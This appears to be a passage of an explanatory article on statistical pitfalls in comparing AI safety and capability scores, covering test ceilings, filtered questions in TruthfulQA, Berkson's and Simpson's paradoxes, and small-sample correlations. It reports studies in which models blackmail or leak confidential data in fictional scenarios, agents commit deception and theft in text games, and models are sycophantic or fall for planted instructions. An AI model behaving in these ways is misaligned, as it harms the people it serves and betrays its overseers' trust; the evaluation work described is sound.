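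With judges like these, repairing a model so that it writes clearly could lower its safety score, even if it refuses as many requests as before. With Llama Guard's error, the same repair would raise the score. Vishnubhotla and colleagues consider "safe" the more appropriate label for nonsense, but that label would give broken models the same credit that AutoGLM gets for tapping the wrong part of the screen. Counting nonsense separately, as Tang and colleagues do with useless actions, avoids both errors.

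Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend that researchers always report perplexity next to safety scores. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to another language model, and high values can mean the answers are incoherent.

### Violations in text games

More capable models tended to have lower safety scores on MACHIAVELLI, the collection of text adventures mentioned earlier. Part of that could come from how the benchmark counts. It has 134 games, and in each scene the player chooses from a list of actions that the benchmark's creators labelled for deception, theft, killing and other wrongs. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, describe the scoring, which adds up the violations over a whole playthrough. Following the creators, they then divide by the average for an agent that picks actions at random:

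violation score = 100 × agent's violations / random agent's average violations.

The points that a player earns are a separate score, which they divide by the total available in the game.

Dividing by the random agent's average corrects for differences between games, so a violent war story doesn't count for more than a school drama. It does not correct for how long an agent plays. If an agent plays through n scenes and commits v violations per scene on average, and the random agent's figures are n₀ and v₀, then

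violation score = 100 × (n / n₀) × (v / v₀).

An agent that commits violations at the same rate per scene as the random agent but lasts twice as long scores 200, because longer play adds violations even when behavior is no worse. More successful play can also add violations, because in some scenes the agent must commit one to make progress, and in others every option is a violation.

Mujtaba and colleagues trained agents only to earn points in ten of the games. These agents earned 29.7% of the available points, compared with 12.0% for random play, and their violation score was 162, compared with 100. All ten kinds of violation increased, from spying (up 30%) to trespassing (up 97%). Either longer playthroughs or agents that ignore ethics whenever points are at stake would produce this pattern. Dividing violations by the number of scenes would help separate the two explanations.

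One result in the same study suggests that most of the extra violations are avoidable. MACHIAVELLI's creators had also designed an agent with an "artificial conscience", a separate model that predicts which actions are harmful and penalises them during training. This agent earned 27.7% of the points, only two percentage points less, and its violation score was 106. Mujtaba and colleagues nonetheless describe the trade-off between reward and ethics as "necessary". Their own method, which steers an agent after training, did lose many more points. With equal weight on points and ethics, it reduced the violation score to 100 and the share of points earned to 15.6%.

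A related benchmark, *TextQuests* (2025), makes it possible to separate success from length of play. Phan, Mazeika and colleagues had language models play 25 text adventures from the 1980s, for at most 500 steps each. They also add up the harm in each game, but they say this total suits only runs of a fixed length and recommend dividing it by the number of steps when lengths differ.

Each model played once without help and once with the games' official hint booklets, which make a model better at the game without changing its training. With the number of steps capped, average progress for the twelve models in the main results doubled from 23% to 46%, while average harm rose only about a tenth, from 17.7 to 19.6. Harm rose for nine models and fell for three. Some of the added harm may come from the hints themselves if they point to harmful solutions. A few runs may also have ended early because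 the model finished the game, which would lower its total harm.

### Total harm and harm per opportunity

One reasonable objection to dividing harm by steps, tasks or opportunities is that an agent's useful work does not reduce the damage to the people it hurts. On this view, a capable agent that causes more total harm is more dangerous, and a score that rises with competence is correct.

For example, one cleaning robot cleans 40 rooms in a shift and breaks something in 5% of them, so it breaks two things. Another keeps getting stuck, so it cleans only five rooms and breaks something in 20% of them, which is one thing. On any given shift, a guest's belongings are safer with the robot that gets stuck. But that robot would need eight shifts to clean all 40 rooms, and it would break eight things instead of two. If a software update stopped it from getting stuck but left it just as clumsy, it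 would break those eight things in a single shift.

Total harm measures how much harm a system will do if it runs unchanged for a given time. A buyer can use harm per completed task to estimate how much damage to expect from a given amount of work. Conditional safety and other measures of harm per opportunity describe how a system behaves when it can act either safely or unsafely. They help predict what will happen when a weak system improves, as long as its behavior in those situations stays the same. That behavior may change, since a robot that sees better may also break fewer things.

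The objection applies only when the harm is real. It can justify adding up violations over a whole MACHIAVELLI playthrough, but not VLA-Arena's penalties for teapots the robot never touched.

Researchers don't have to choose one measure in advance. Jiang recommends that leaderboards report penalties separately for successes and failures. With those two figures and the success rate, readers can calculate both the average penalty per attempt and the penalty per completed task. The separate figures would also have shown immediately that π0's penalties came almost entirely from its successes.

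## Tests that are too easy, too hard or built to defeat one model

Even on a test with a fair scoring rule, scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. A model that scores 98% on a capability test can gain at most two points but lose 98, while a model that scores 4% on a safety test can lose only four. Almost any disturbance will therefore lower the capability score and raise the safety score.

Suppose a developer trains a model on useless data, and the training scrambles its behaviour on a tenth of all questions, so that it passes or fails those at the toss of a coin. A score of s becomes 0.9s + 0.1 × 50%, which is a change of

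0.1 × (50% − s).

Capability falls from 98% to 93.2%, and safety rises from 4% to 8.6%. The training damaged the model and taught it nothing about safety, but the developer seems to have traded capability for safety. The same damage would have lowered both scores by 4.8 points if the model had started at 98% on both tests, and would have changed neither score if it had started at 50%.

A drop of one percentage point also reflects a larger change in the ratio of passes to failures near the top of the scale than in the middle. The log-odds of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of that ratio. At 99% a model passes 99 questions for each one it fails, and at 98% it passes 49. The ratio has roughly halved, and the log-odds have fallen by 0.70. The same fall takes a model from 50% to about 33%. If one method of safety training lowered the log-odds of a strong model at 99% and a weak model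 at 50% by this amount, a researcher could report a safety tax of one point for the strong model and 17 for the weak one, and conclude that safety training reduces capability less in more capable models.

A common assumption in the theory of testing is that the log-odds of a right answer equal a model's ability minus the question's difficulty. If that holds, log-odds are the natural scale. A user who counts mistakes may still prefer percentage points, because over 10,000 requests the strong model makes about 100 more mistakes than before and the weak one about 1,700 more.

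### When a ceiling weakens a correlation and when it creates one

Ceilings usually weaken correlations, because models that differ receive the same score. Suppose that capability and true safety follow a joint bell curve across models, and that a test reports safety correctly up to some maximum. Then

reported correlation = true correlation × correlation between true and reported safety.

The last factor is positive and at most 1, so the ceiling can weaken the correlation but can't change its sign. If the safer half of the models all get the maximum score, the factor is 0.86, and a true correlation of −0.60 appears as −0.51.

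Wang and colleagues found such a ceiling in the jailbreak test they compared with AgentHarm. Under one test condition, 11 of 22 models refused everything, and the correlation, adjusted for general knowledge, was +0.50. The correlation of +0.72 mentioned earlier uses scores averaged over three conditions, which left no model at the ceiling.

The ceiling probably explains only part of that difference. By the usual formula for ties, a tie among 11 models would lower a rank correlation of 0.72 to between 0.65 and 0.69. Averaging over three conditions also smooths out the peculiarities of each, which could raise the correlation further. Chance may also have contributed, since the 95% interval around 0.72 runs from 0.17 to 0.97 when Wang and colleagues resample the developers.

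A ceiling can create or reverse a correlation if the true relationship changes direction. In this invented example, ability rises in equal steps from model I to model N, while safety first rises and then falls.

| Model | Safety | Easy capability test | Hard capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| J | 50 | 60 | 0 |
| K | 70 | 80 | 0 |
| L | 70 | 100 | 20 |
| M | 50 | 100 | 40 |
| N | 30 | 100 | 60 |

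Across the six models, safety and ability have a Pearson correlation of zero. Safety's correlation is +0.35 with scores on the easy test, which can't distinguish between the strong models, and −0.35 with scores on the hard test, which can't distinguish between the weak ones. A researcher who switched from the easy test to the hard one would see an apparent trade-off even though the models had not changed.

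A correlation can also depend on the few models that are not at the ceiling. If 20 of 22 models get a perfect safety score and the two most capable ones score lower, the rank correlation between capability and safety is −0.50, however small the shortfall. Ceilings on capability tests also cause problems when researchers adjust safety scores for capability. If the best models all get the same capability score, the adjustment can't remove the differences in ability between them, so the adjusted safety scores may still reflect ability.

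### Outgrown tests and their replacements

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest observed on it. That maximum can be below 100%, for example because some reference answers are wrong. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. They add that saturation depends on which models are compared, so a test that no longer separates the leading models may still separate smaller ones.

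Small differences between high scores are easy to overinterpret. On a test of 1,000 questions, scores of 99.0% and 98.5% mean 10 and 15 mistakes, a difference that chance often produces. Yet only 16% of 445 articles on benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to a review also cited by Ulurmak and Kurban.

Safety tests can also become too easy as models improve. In the system card for GPT-5 (2025), the safety report that accompanied the model, OpenAI described its standard test of requests for disallowed content as "relatively saturated". Recent models handled it almost perfectly, so it no longer gave a useful signal of small changes in safety. OpenAI introduced a harder set of conversations that resemble real use. According to the system card for GPT-5.5 (2026), OpenAI deliberately made this set difficult and built it around cases chosen for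 how its existing models had handled them.

Choosing cases in this way can introduce a new bias. Suppose an old and a new model each mishandle 5% of requests, independently of each other. On a set containing only requests that the old model mishandled, the old model scores 0% and the new one 95%, although they are equally safe. If OpenAI mainly kept cases that its models had handled badly, those models will look worse on the set than equally safe models that weren't used to select the cases. The hard set of OR-Bench, which consists of requests that leading models had refused, has a similar bias.

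### TruthfulQA and the model it was tested on

When the model used to select the questions is also the largest in the comparison, the bias against it can look like a drawback of greater capability. This bias may have affected the first results from TruthfulQA, in which larger models were less truthful.

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) collected 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. They tested their first questions on GPT-3-175B, the largest version of GPT-3, and dropped those that it consistently answered correctly, which left 437 "filtered" questions. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more without testing them on the model.

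TruthfulQA counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" was truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave the answer "You smash a mirror," which earned full marks for truth. The largest model gave the false answer that you would have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues therefore also recorded whether answers were informative.

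The table gives results for GPT-3 and for GPT-Neo/J, a similar family of models that was not used for filtering. The two middle columns show average truth scores, which give partial credit for partly true answers. The scores on filtered questions are calculated from the published scores on all questions and on unfiltered questions.

| Model (parameters) | Truthful answers | Filtered questions | Unfiltered questions | Truthful and informative answers |
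|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million | 37.0% | 28.8 | 37.8 | 14.2% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 30.3 | 31.6 | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 21.7 | 25.8 | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4% | 14.4 | 28.4 | 18.2% |
| GPT-Neo/J, 125 million | 43.6% | 38.6 | 38.4 | 10.3% |
| GPT-Neo/J, 1.3 billion | 37.9% | 32.0 | 38.2 | 16.2% |
| GPT-Neo/J, 2.7 billion | 40.0% | 38.3 | 37.0 | 21.9% |
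| GPT-Neo/J, 6 billion | 26.8% | 23.8 | 28.7 | 18.2% |

From the smallest GPT-3 to the largest, the share of truthful answers fell by almost 17 points, but the share that were both truthful and informative rose by four. The whole decline came from truthful but uninformative answers, which fell from 22.8% to 2.2%. About one in five informative answers was true at either size, so the largest model was hardly more likely to be wrong when it gave an informative answer, but it gave them far more often. Users would still notice, because false and informative answers rose from 58.5% to 79.4%.

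But credit for empty answers can't be the only cause, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, in which they chose among given answers. The largest GPT-Neo/J was 12% less truthful on it than the smallest. None of the models did significantly better than random guessing, though, so the comparison is weak evidence of what they knew.

Filtering clearly mattered between the two largest versions of GPT-3. The larger version's score was lower on the filtered questions (14.4, down from 21.7) but higher on the others (28.4, up from 25.8). But filtering alone doesn't explain the decline, because over the whole range of sizes, the scores of both GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J fell on both sets of questions.

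GPT-Neo/J isn't a fully independent check, because its training data resembled GPT-3's. Its decline was also steeper on the filtered questions than on the unfiltered ones, which would be expected if questions that GPT-3 gets wrong tend to be hard for similar models too. Even the unfiltered questions came from people who had just learned what kinds of questions GPT-3 gets wrong.

Better evidence comes from two experiments in which Lin and colleagues changed the questions. In the first, they edited one to three words to turn a question about a misconception into ordinary trivia, for example by asking about the origin of chocolate chip cookies instead of fortune cookies. Larger models did better on the edited questions. In the second, they paraphrased the original questions, and the largest GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J models still did worse than smaller ones, so the wording probably did not cause the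 result. Lin and colleagues concluded that larger models had learned human misconceptions more thoroughly, and *Inverse Scaling* (2023) gives the same interpretation.

### Why the pattern reversed

Within months, a different family of models showed the opposite trend. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, tested Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, and smaller models trained on the same data. They used a multiple-choice version of the test with one correct answer per question, on which random guessing would score 22.6%. With the prompt that Lin and colleagues had used, accuracy rose from 22.5% at 1.4 billion parameters to 27.3% at 280 billion. When the prompt also listed the possible answers, accuracy rose from 21.7% to 29.5%, and with ten worked examples it rose from 22.0% to 43.7%.

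By 2024 the relationship was strongly positive. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of +81.2% between TruthfulQA and capability among chat models, also using the multiple-choice version. Several changes since the first results could each have contributed.

The filter had not targeted the newer models. Rae and colleagues suggest this might explain why Gopher did better than GPT-3, but it does not explain the earlier decline in GPT-Neo/J.

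Training had also changed. Lin and colleagues report that an Anthropic model improved with size after it was trained to act as if it had been instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. Without that training, it got worse with size, as GPT-3 had. This is strong evidence that training can reverse the trend. But chat training isn't necessary for a positive correlation, since Ren and colleagues found one of +69.7% among base models.

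Rae and colleagues found that larger Gopher models were more accurate in every format they tried, though the amount of improvement varied with the format. Their result therefore doesn't depend on listing the answers. It doesn't show how the models would have compared if they had written their own answers and received credit for saying nothing.

The questions had also been public since 2021, so later models may have seen them in training. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) wrote new questions to match the unfiltered ones in TruthfulQA's "misconceptions" category, and people could not tell the two sets apart. Some of the 20 models tested scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions, and GPT-4 scored 11 points higher. Exposure to the questions would strengthen the correlation with capability only if more capable models gained more from it. Exposure can't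 explain Gopher's result, because Rae and colleagues had assembled its training data about a year before the questions came out.

Greater knowledge may also have played a part. A model with no information about a topic scores at chance, one that has learned only the popular belief scores below chance, and one that has also learned why the belief is false scores higher. Scores on the same test would then fall at first as capability increases and rise later.

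The published results can't separate these causes, because the model families differ in size, data, training and exposure all at once. Separating them would require running old and new models in both formats on unpublished questions. Haimes and colleagues note that the version of GPT-3 used for filtering is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the comparison with that model.

*When Slower Isn't Truer* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) also reports that apparently more capable models are less truthful. Fang and colleagues asked more than 50 models about misleading images. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did worse than chat models from the same families. Five chat models also lost 2.8 to 8.3 points of accuracy when told to reason step by step. Since the models were otherwise unchanged, neither filtering nor differences in training can explain that drop.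 But the result concerns only one way of answering, so it doesn't establish that more capable models are generally less truthful.

### Ways to recover the lost information

The most direct remedy is to use questions of suitable difficulty. If a model's log-odds of passing a question depend on its ability minus the question's difficulty, the question gives information about ability in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of passing. A question with a 50% chance then gives about as much information as 25 questions with a 99% chance.

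To find hard questions without targeting one model, researchers can choose them by subject or by how well people answer them, or filter them with models they will leave out of the comparison. Filtering against several models spreads the bias but doesn't remove it, because all of those models start at a disadvantage. Reporting results on unfiltered questions separately, as Lin and colleagues did, at least lets readers see how much the filter matters.

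For scores already collected, converting to log-odds spreads out the differences that percentages compress near 0% and 100%. It can't distinguish models that all score 100%, because their log-odds are all infinite. Adding half a pass and half a failure to each model's results is a common way to keep the log-odds finite, but the value for a perfect score then depends on the test's length, at 5.3 for 100 questions and 7.6 for 1,000.

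When researchers can see the probabilities a model assigns to its options, they can also measure how close it came to a wrong answer. Fang and colleagues subtract the log-probability of the most likely wrong option from that of the right one. This margin can shrink even while every answer stays right. To compare models, they divide it by the gap between the log-probabilities of the model's most and least likely options. The result must lie between −1 and 1, so the measure again has a ceiling, though models reach it less easily than they reach 100% accuracy.

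Statistical models for censored data treat a perfect score as a lower bound on a model's safety. The best known, the Tobit model, assumes

true safety = a + b × capability + random error

reported safety = the smaller of true safety and the maximum score.

The method then finds the values of a and b that make the observed scores most likely. For each model at the ceiling, it uses only the probability that the model's true safety is at or above the maximum. The estimate depends on the assumed straight line and the assumed shape of the random error. When half the models are at the ceiling, as in the single-condition test by Wang and colleagues, there is little data to check either assumption.

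Correct answers may still differ in quality. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compares correct solutions in pairs to recover differences between models. In tests on 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, these judgements predicted capability better than a baseline, but the advantage shrank as the study restricted the comparison to questions that more of the strongest models had solved. The easiest questions provide the least information about capability, even when a judge reads the full solutions.

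## Which models are compared

Even with fair tests of the right difficulty, the correlation between safety and capability depends on which models a researcher compares. That choice can create a negative correlation between unrelated scores or hide a real trade-off.

### Keeping only the best models

*Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) describes a bell that rings when at least one of two coins lands heads. The coins are independent, but anyone who hears the bell and sees one tail knows the other coin landed heads. Among the tosses that ring the bell, the two results have a correlation of −0.5. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital patients in 1946.

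The same thing happens if a comparison includes only models that are good enough overall. A model that is weak in either safety or capability then gets in only if it is very strong in the other.

To see how strong the effect is, let safety X and capability Y be independent and follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. Only models whose sum X + Y exceeds some bar enter the comparison. The sum and the difference X − Y are also independent, each with variance 2, so the bar narrows the spread of the sum and leaves the difference alone. If a fraction v of the sum's variance remains,

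cov(X, Y) = [var(X + Y) − var(X − Y)] / 4 = (v − 1)/2

var(X) = var(Y) = [var(X + Y) + var(X − Y)] / 4 = (v + 1)/2

correlation = (v − 1)/(v + 1).

For a bell curve cut off k standard deviations above its mean, v = 1 + kλ − λ², where λ is the average of the part above the cut, in standard deviations from the original mean. Keeping the top half means k = 0 and λ = 0.80, so v is 0.36 and the correlation is −0.47. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for models whose safety and capability have a correlation of +0.5 before selection.

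| Share of models kept | Variance of the sum that remains (v) | Correlation if the scores are independent | Correlation if it was +0.5 before selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.71 | −0.17 | +0.36 |
| 50% | 0.36 | −0.47 | +0.04 |
| 25% | 0.24 | −0.61 | −0.16 |
| 10% | 0.17 | −0.71 | −0.33 |

Real selection is usually looser, because price, speed and ease of access also affect which models people compare. If these factors together vary as much as safety and capability combined, the correlation between independent safety and capability scores is only −0.19 when the top half of models is included and −0.26 when only the top tenth is.

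Munafò and colleagues simulated a study that recruits about 500,000 of nine million people and found that selection had small effects. In their strongest setting, a rise of one standard deviation in either of two traits multiplied the odds of missing the study by 1.8. Selection then produced a regression coefficient of −0.008 between one trait and a genetic score correlated at 0.30 with the other. That coefficient is clearly different from zero with half a million people, but it would go unnoticed among 26 models.

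The form of the rule also matters. If a model has to pass one bar for safety and a separate one for capability, independent scores stay independent, because high capability does nothing for a model that misses the safety bar. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, explain this with the model

log P(admitted) = δ₀ + δ₁X + δ₂Y + δ₃XY.

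They prove that selection changes the slope of a linear regression of Y on X by δ₃ times the residual variance, so the slope stays the same when δ₃ is zero. If each score has its own bar, the chance of admission is the chance of passing one bar multiplied by the chance of passing the other. The logarithm of that product is a sum with no term that combines X and Y, so δ₃ is zero. When strength on one score can make up for weakness on the other, δ₃ is negative and selection lowers the correlation.

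### How real filters work

The closest match to a bar on the sum comes from Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Libra-Leaderboard*. They ranked 26 models from 14 organisations by a single score that combines safety x and capability y, both between 0 and 1:

combined score = 1 − √{[(1 − x)² + (1 − y)²] / 2}.

The formula measures how close a model comes to a perfect score on both, and it rewards balance more than a plain average would. Rewarding balance also makes it less prone to Berkson's paradox. If x and y were independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, their correlation among models above any cutoff of at least 0.5 would be −0.30 under this formula and −0.50 under a plain average. Since the leaderboard shows all 26 models, only a researcher who selects the top few would have this problem.

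The evidence of selection is much stronger for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested there before releasing Llama 4. Some companies could choose to publish only their best result, and the organisers had retired 205 of 243 public models without announcing it.

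However, this filter selects models by users' preferences, so it would create a correlation between safety and capability only if the votes depended on both. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily agents take dangerous actions, found a correlation of about 0.10 between Arena scores and safety. This suggests the effect is small, but the figure comes from models that had already reached the leaderboard.

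When deciding what to release, a company might hold back every model that falls below a minimum safety standard, however capable it is, or it might accept weaker safety if a model is exceptionally capable. Finding out which rule companies follow would require test results for the models they decided not to release, and they rarely publish those.

Authors who report only competitive models may apply a similar filter, but the evidence is indirect. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, looked at systems that diagnose brain disorders from scans or speech. Published accuracy was lower in larger studies, although more data shouldn't make a properly trained system worse. They argue that results vary more in small studies and mostly the high ones get published, and that overfitting further inflates the accuracy small studies report.

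Their correction for both problems put the accuracy limit for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans at 88%, with an interval of 84% to 96%. A later study with a sample of 85,721 reported 91%. For autism, the corrected limit was 87%, with an interval of 80% to 93%, but a later study with a sample of 1,026 reached only 75%. A publication filter can plausibly create a spurious negative relationship, but the relationship here was between accuracy and sample size, and it is unknown whether such a filter also creates one between safety and capability.

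### Plotting only the frontier

A chart that shows only the frontier always suggests a perfect trade-off. As the first section explained, a frontier can only slope downward, so the rank correlation among the models on it is −1. The chart leaves out every model that another one dominates. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) defines one model as dominating another if it scores at least as high on both measures and higher on at least one.

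The eight invented models from the first section, A to H, show how much this can distort the correlation. Across all eight, safety and capability have a rank correlation of +0.26. Model D scores 80 on capability and 70 on safety, so it dominates C, E, F, G and H. Only A, B and D remain on the frontier, and the correlation among those three is −1.

Frontiers usually contain few models. Rank some models from most to least capable and suppose that safety is unrelated to capability. The model in place k is on the frontier only if it is the safest of the top k, which has a probability of 1/k. The expected number on the frontier is therefore

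1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

or about four out of 26. A researcher who draws a line through those four discards 22 models, most of which would have shown that there was no relationship.

A frontier is still useful to a buyer, who has no reason to choose a model when another is better on both scores. It can also show progress, if new models are better on both scores than those on the old frontier. Plotting the other models in the background preserves these uses and lets readers see the overall relationship between the scores.

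### Pooling developers, generations and languages

Simpson's paradox occurs when a trend within several groups disappears or reverses once the groups are combined. In this invented example, two developers each have three models, and safety rises with capability within each developer's models.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer, capability | 40 | 50 | 60 |
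| First developer, safety | 80 | 84 | 88 |
| Second developer, capability | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Second developer, safety | 50 | 54 | 58 |

The rank correlation is +1 within each developer but −0.54 across all six models. Splitting the covariance shows why:

total covariance = average covariance within developers + covariance between developers' averages

−198 = 27 − 225.

The second developer's models are on average 30 points more capable and 30 points less safe, and this difference between the developers outweighs the pattern inside each company. A buyer who wants the most capable of the six models has to accept a lower safety score. But the pooled correlation gives neither developer a reason to think that making its next model more capable will make it less safe.

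Generations of models can differ in the same way. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in Google's larger Pro models and smaller Flash models. Pro was more sycophantic than Flash in generation 2.5 (1.94 to 1.71) but slightly less sycophantic in generation 3.0 (1.46 to 1.53). Averaging the two generations gives 1.70 for Pro and 1.62 for Flash, which suggests that larger models are slightly more sycophantic, even though this isn't the case in the newer generation. Each figure comes from only a few models, so the reversal may not hold for others.

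Pooling results across models and languages can also make capability appear to protect against attacks. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found a correlation of −0.47 between accuracy on general knowledge and the success rate of attacks. After it removed each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03. The models scored 89.2% on knowledge in English and 87.7% in Spanish, while attacks succeeded 34.5% of the time in English and 48.3% in Spanish. Something other than general ability probably explains most of the difference in attack success, but the study can't separate the effect of a language from that of the country its questions concern.

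Comparing versions of the same model removes differences between developers. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) studies quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory. It covers 51 versions of six models and 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure. The two measures in every pairing were positively correlated in at least one model and negatively correlated in at least one other.

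Kadadekar presents this as a case of Simpson's paradox and a reason to distrust pooled correlations. But the signs would split even if quality and safety were unrelated. Each model's correlation would then be equally likely to be positive or negative, and all six would agree only one time in 32. We would therefore expect about 35 of the 36 pairings to split by chance.

Individual versions give better evidence. In nine of them, quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least ten percentage points. One version of Llama 3.2 1B gained 8.5 points on BERTScore, which compares answers with reference texts, while its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 68 percentage points. In two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, quality and safety both fell sharply. A single correlation across all 51 versions would not describe either model's results.

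### A trade-off that vanished with more models

When a study compares only a few models, chance alone can produce a strong correlation. Wang and colleagues documented a case in their audit of agent-safety tests, the same audit that found an "always unsafe" program outscoring real models. They wanted to know whether a developer would choose the same model using different safety tests. They used the official software to run four tests on up to 22 models from nine organisations. All the models were released in 2024 or 2025.

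| Test | What the model has to do | Models with usable scores |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Label 571 logs of agents' actions as safe or unsafe | 21 |
| InjecAgent | Ignore malicious instructions planted in 300 tool results | 22 |
| AgentHarm | Decline 44 harmful tasks that it could carry out with tools | 19 |
| AgentDojo | Complete tasks in a simulated workplace chat while ignoring planted instructions | 5 |

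Eighteen models had scores on the first three tests, which ranked them very differently. Llama 3.1 8B, which labelled almost every R-Judge log unsafe, had the best safety score on AgentHarm (0.89). OpenAI's o3-mini did well on both R-Judge and AgentHarm.

The correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm safety and R-Judge specificity, mentioned in the first section, came from the first seven models. Among these, models that avoided harmful tasks seemed more likely to see danger in harmless records, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. The two scores measure kinds of safe behaviour (avoiding harmful tasks and recognising harmless records) and not general ability, so this example shows how easily a small sample can suggest a trade-off but is not evidence about one between safety and capability.

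To test how easily a small sample could produce a strong correlation, they drew random sets of seven from the 18 models. A quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, which is about as often as two unrelated rankings of seven would. The correlation across all 18 models was also unstable. It ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which single organisation's models they removed, so the value near zero is no more certain than the trade-off was.

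The positive correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU also shrank as models were added, from 0.85 among the first nine to 0.16 among 20.

Researchers who compare several tests at once have more chances of finding a false trade-off. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ran twelve models through four tests, whose rankings agreed no better than random ones. In one of the six pairs of tests, models that were more easily fooled by planted instructions were less likely to misbehave in pursuit of a goal. The correlation was −0.53 on Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, with a p-value of 0.016. Six independent comparisons of unrelated scores would produce at least one p-value that low about 9% of the time, and the result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

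### Capability and blackmail

The audit also compares safety with general ability. Wang and colleagues measured capability by averaging each model's standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA. To measure safety, they placed models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak confidential information, and recorded 100 decisions from each model. Mistral Large did one or the other in 85% of its decisions, and o3-mini in 1%.

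Across 21 models, capability scores had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaking, and +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks. More knowledgeable models were thus more useful but seemed somewhat more likely to do harm. Wang and colleagues then added 19 models in two stages.

| Models | Number | Correlation of capability with avoiding blackmail and leaking |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 21 | −0.44 |
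| Added in the first stage | 6 | +0.54 |
| Added in the second stage | 13 | +0.01 |
| All added models | 19 | +0.07 |
| All models | 40 | −0.16 |

The change in the correlation from −0.44 with 21 models to −0.16 with 40 is weak evidence of another vanishing trade-off. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78, which includes zero. Both correlations are also uncertain, with intervals of −0.85 to +0.09 at 21 models and −0.54 to +0.22 at 40. Before the second stage, Wang and colleagues predicted that the correlation would be between −0.20 and +0.25 and that its interval would exclude −0.44. Only the first prediction was correct.

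A different mix of developers doesn't explain the change. In sets of 21 models drawn from the larger group, with the same number from each developer as in the original sample, the typical correlation was −0.17.

Within single developers, the correlation ranged from −1.00 for Mistral (four models) to +0.71 for Anthropic (five models). It was −0.90 for five Qwen models and +0.59 for OpenAI's eight. The average over six developers, weighted by the number of models, was −0.14, almost the same as the −0.16 across all 40 models, so pooling developers doesn't explain the weak negative correlation that remains. The figures for single developers mean little because each covers so few models. Two unrelated rankings of four models, for example, are exact opposites one time in 24.

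The choice of safety test also matters. The correlation between jailbreak resistance and capability was +0.08 across 21 models and +0.34 across 41, and the interval for the change again includes zero. In both samples, more capable models were, if anything, slightly harder to jailbreak.

Three models with nearly the same capability score also differed widely in how often they avoided blackmail and leaking: o3-mini did so in 99% of its decisions, Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. If there is a limit on how safe a model of that capability can be, DeepSeek-V3 was far below it.

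Wang and colleagues describe several limits of their work. They planned each stage after seeing earlier results, and the 40 models include the 21 whose results had suggested the trade-off, so the larger sample isn't an independent test. They ran each model once. MMLU and GPQA measure knowledge rather than skill with tools, the blackmail scenarios are fictional, and scores on the blackmail and leaking halves agreed only moderately. They draw no causal conclusion from the differences between developers. With 18 models, a study like theirs would need a true correlation of about 0.62 to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so it could easily miss a moderate trade-off.

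### How differences in resources hide a trade-off

A larger and more varied sample can make the opposite error, missing a real trade-off, more likely. Families with expensive houses tend to have expensive cars because they have more money, even though no family can spend the same money on both. In 1986 the biologists Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong used this reasoning to explain why animals often don't show the trade-offs that theory predicts. The Y-model and the budgets of the invented models E to H, described in the first section, follow their account.

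For AI models, a major resource is training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training. It can differ by a factor of thousands between a small open model and a leading commercial one. Suppose a developer has a compute budget B and spends a share a of it on capability and the rest on safety, and each score rises with the logarithm of the compute spent on it:

capability = log(aB) = log a + log B

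safety = log((1 − a)B) = log(1 − a) + log B.

The budget enters both scores with the same sign. If budgets and shares vary independently between developers,

cov(capability, safety) ≈ var(log B) − v / [m(1 − m)],

where m and v are the mean and variance of the share. With an even split on average and a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the second term is 0.01/0.25 = 0.04. The table shows the correlation for budgets that vary by different amounts.

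| Typical difference between budgets (one standard deviation) | Correlation of safety with capability |
|---|---|
| About 10% | −0.60 |
| About 20% | 0 |
| A factor of 2 | +0.85 |
| A factor of 10 | +0.98 |

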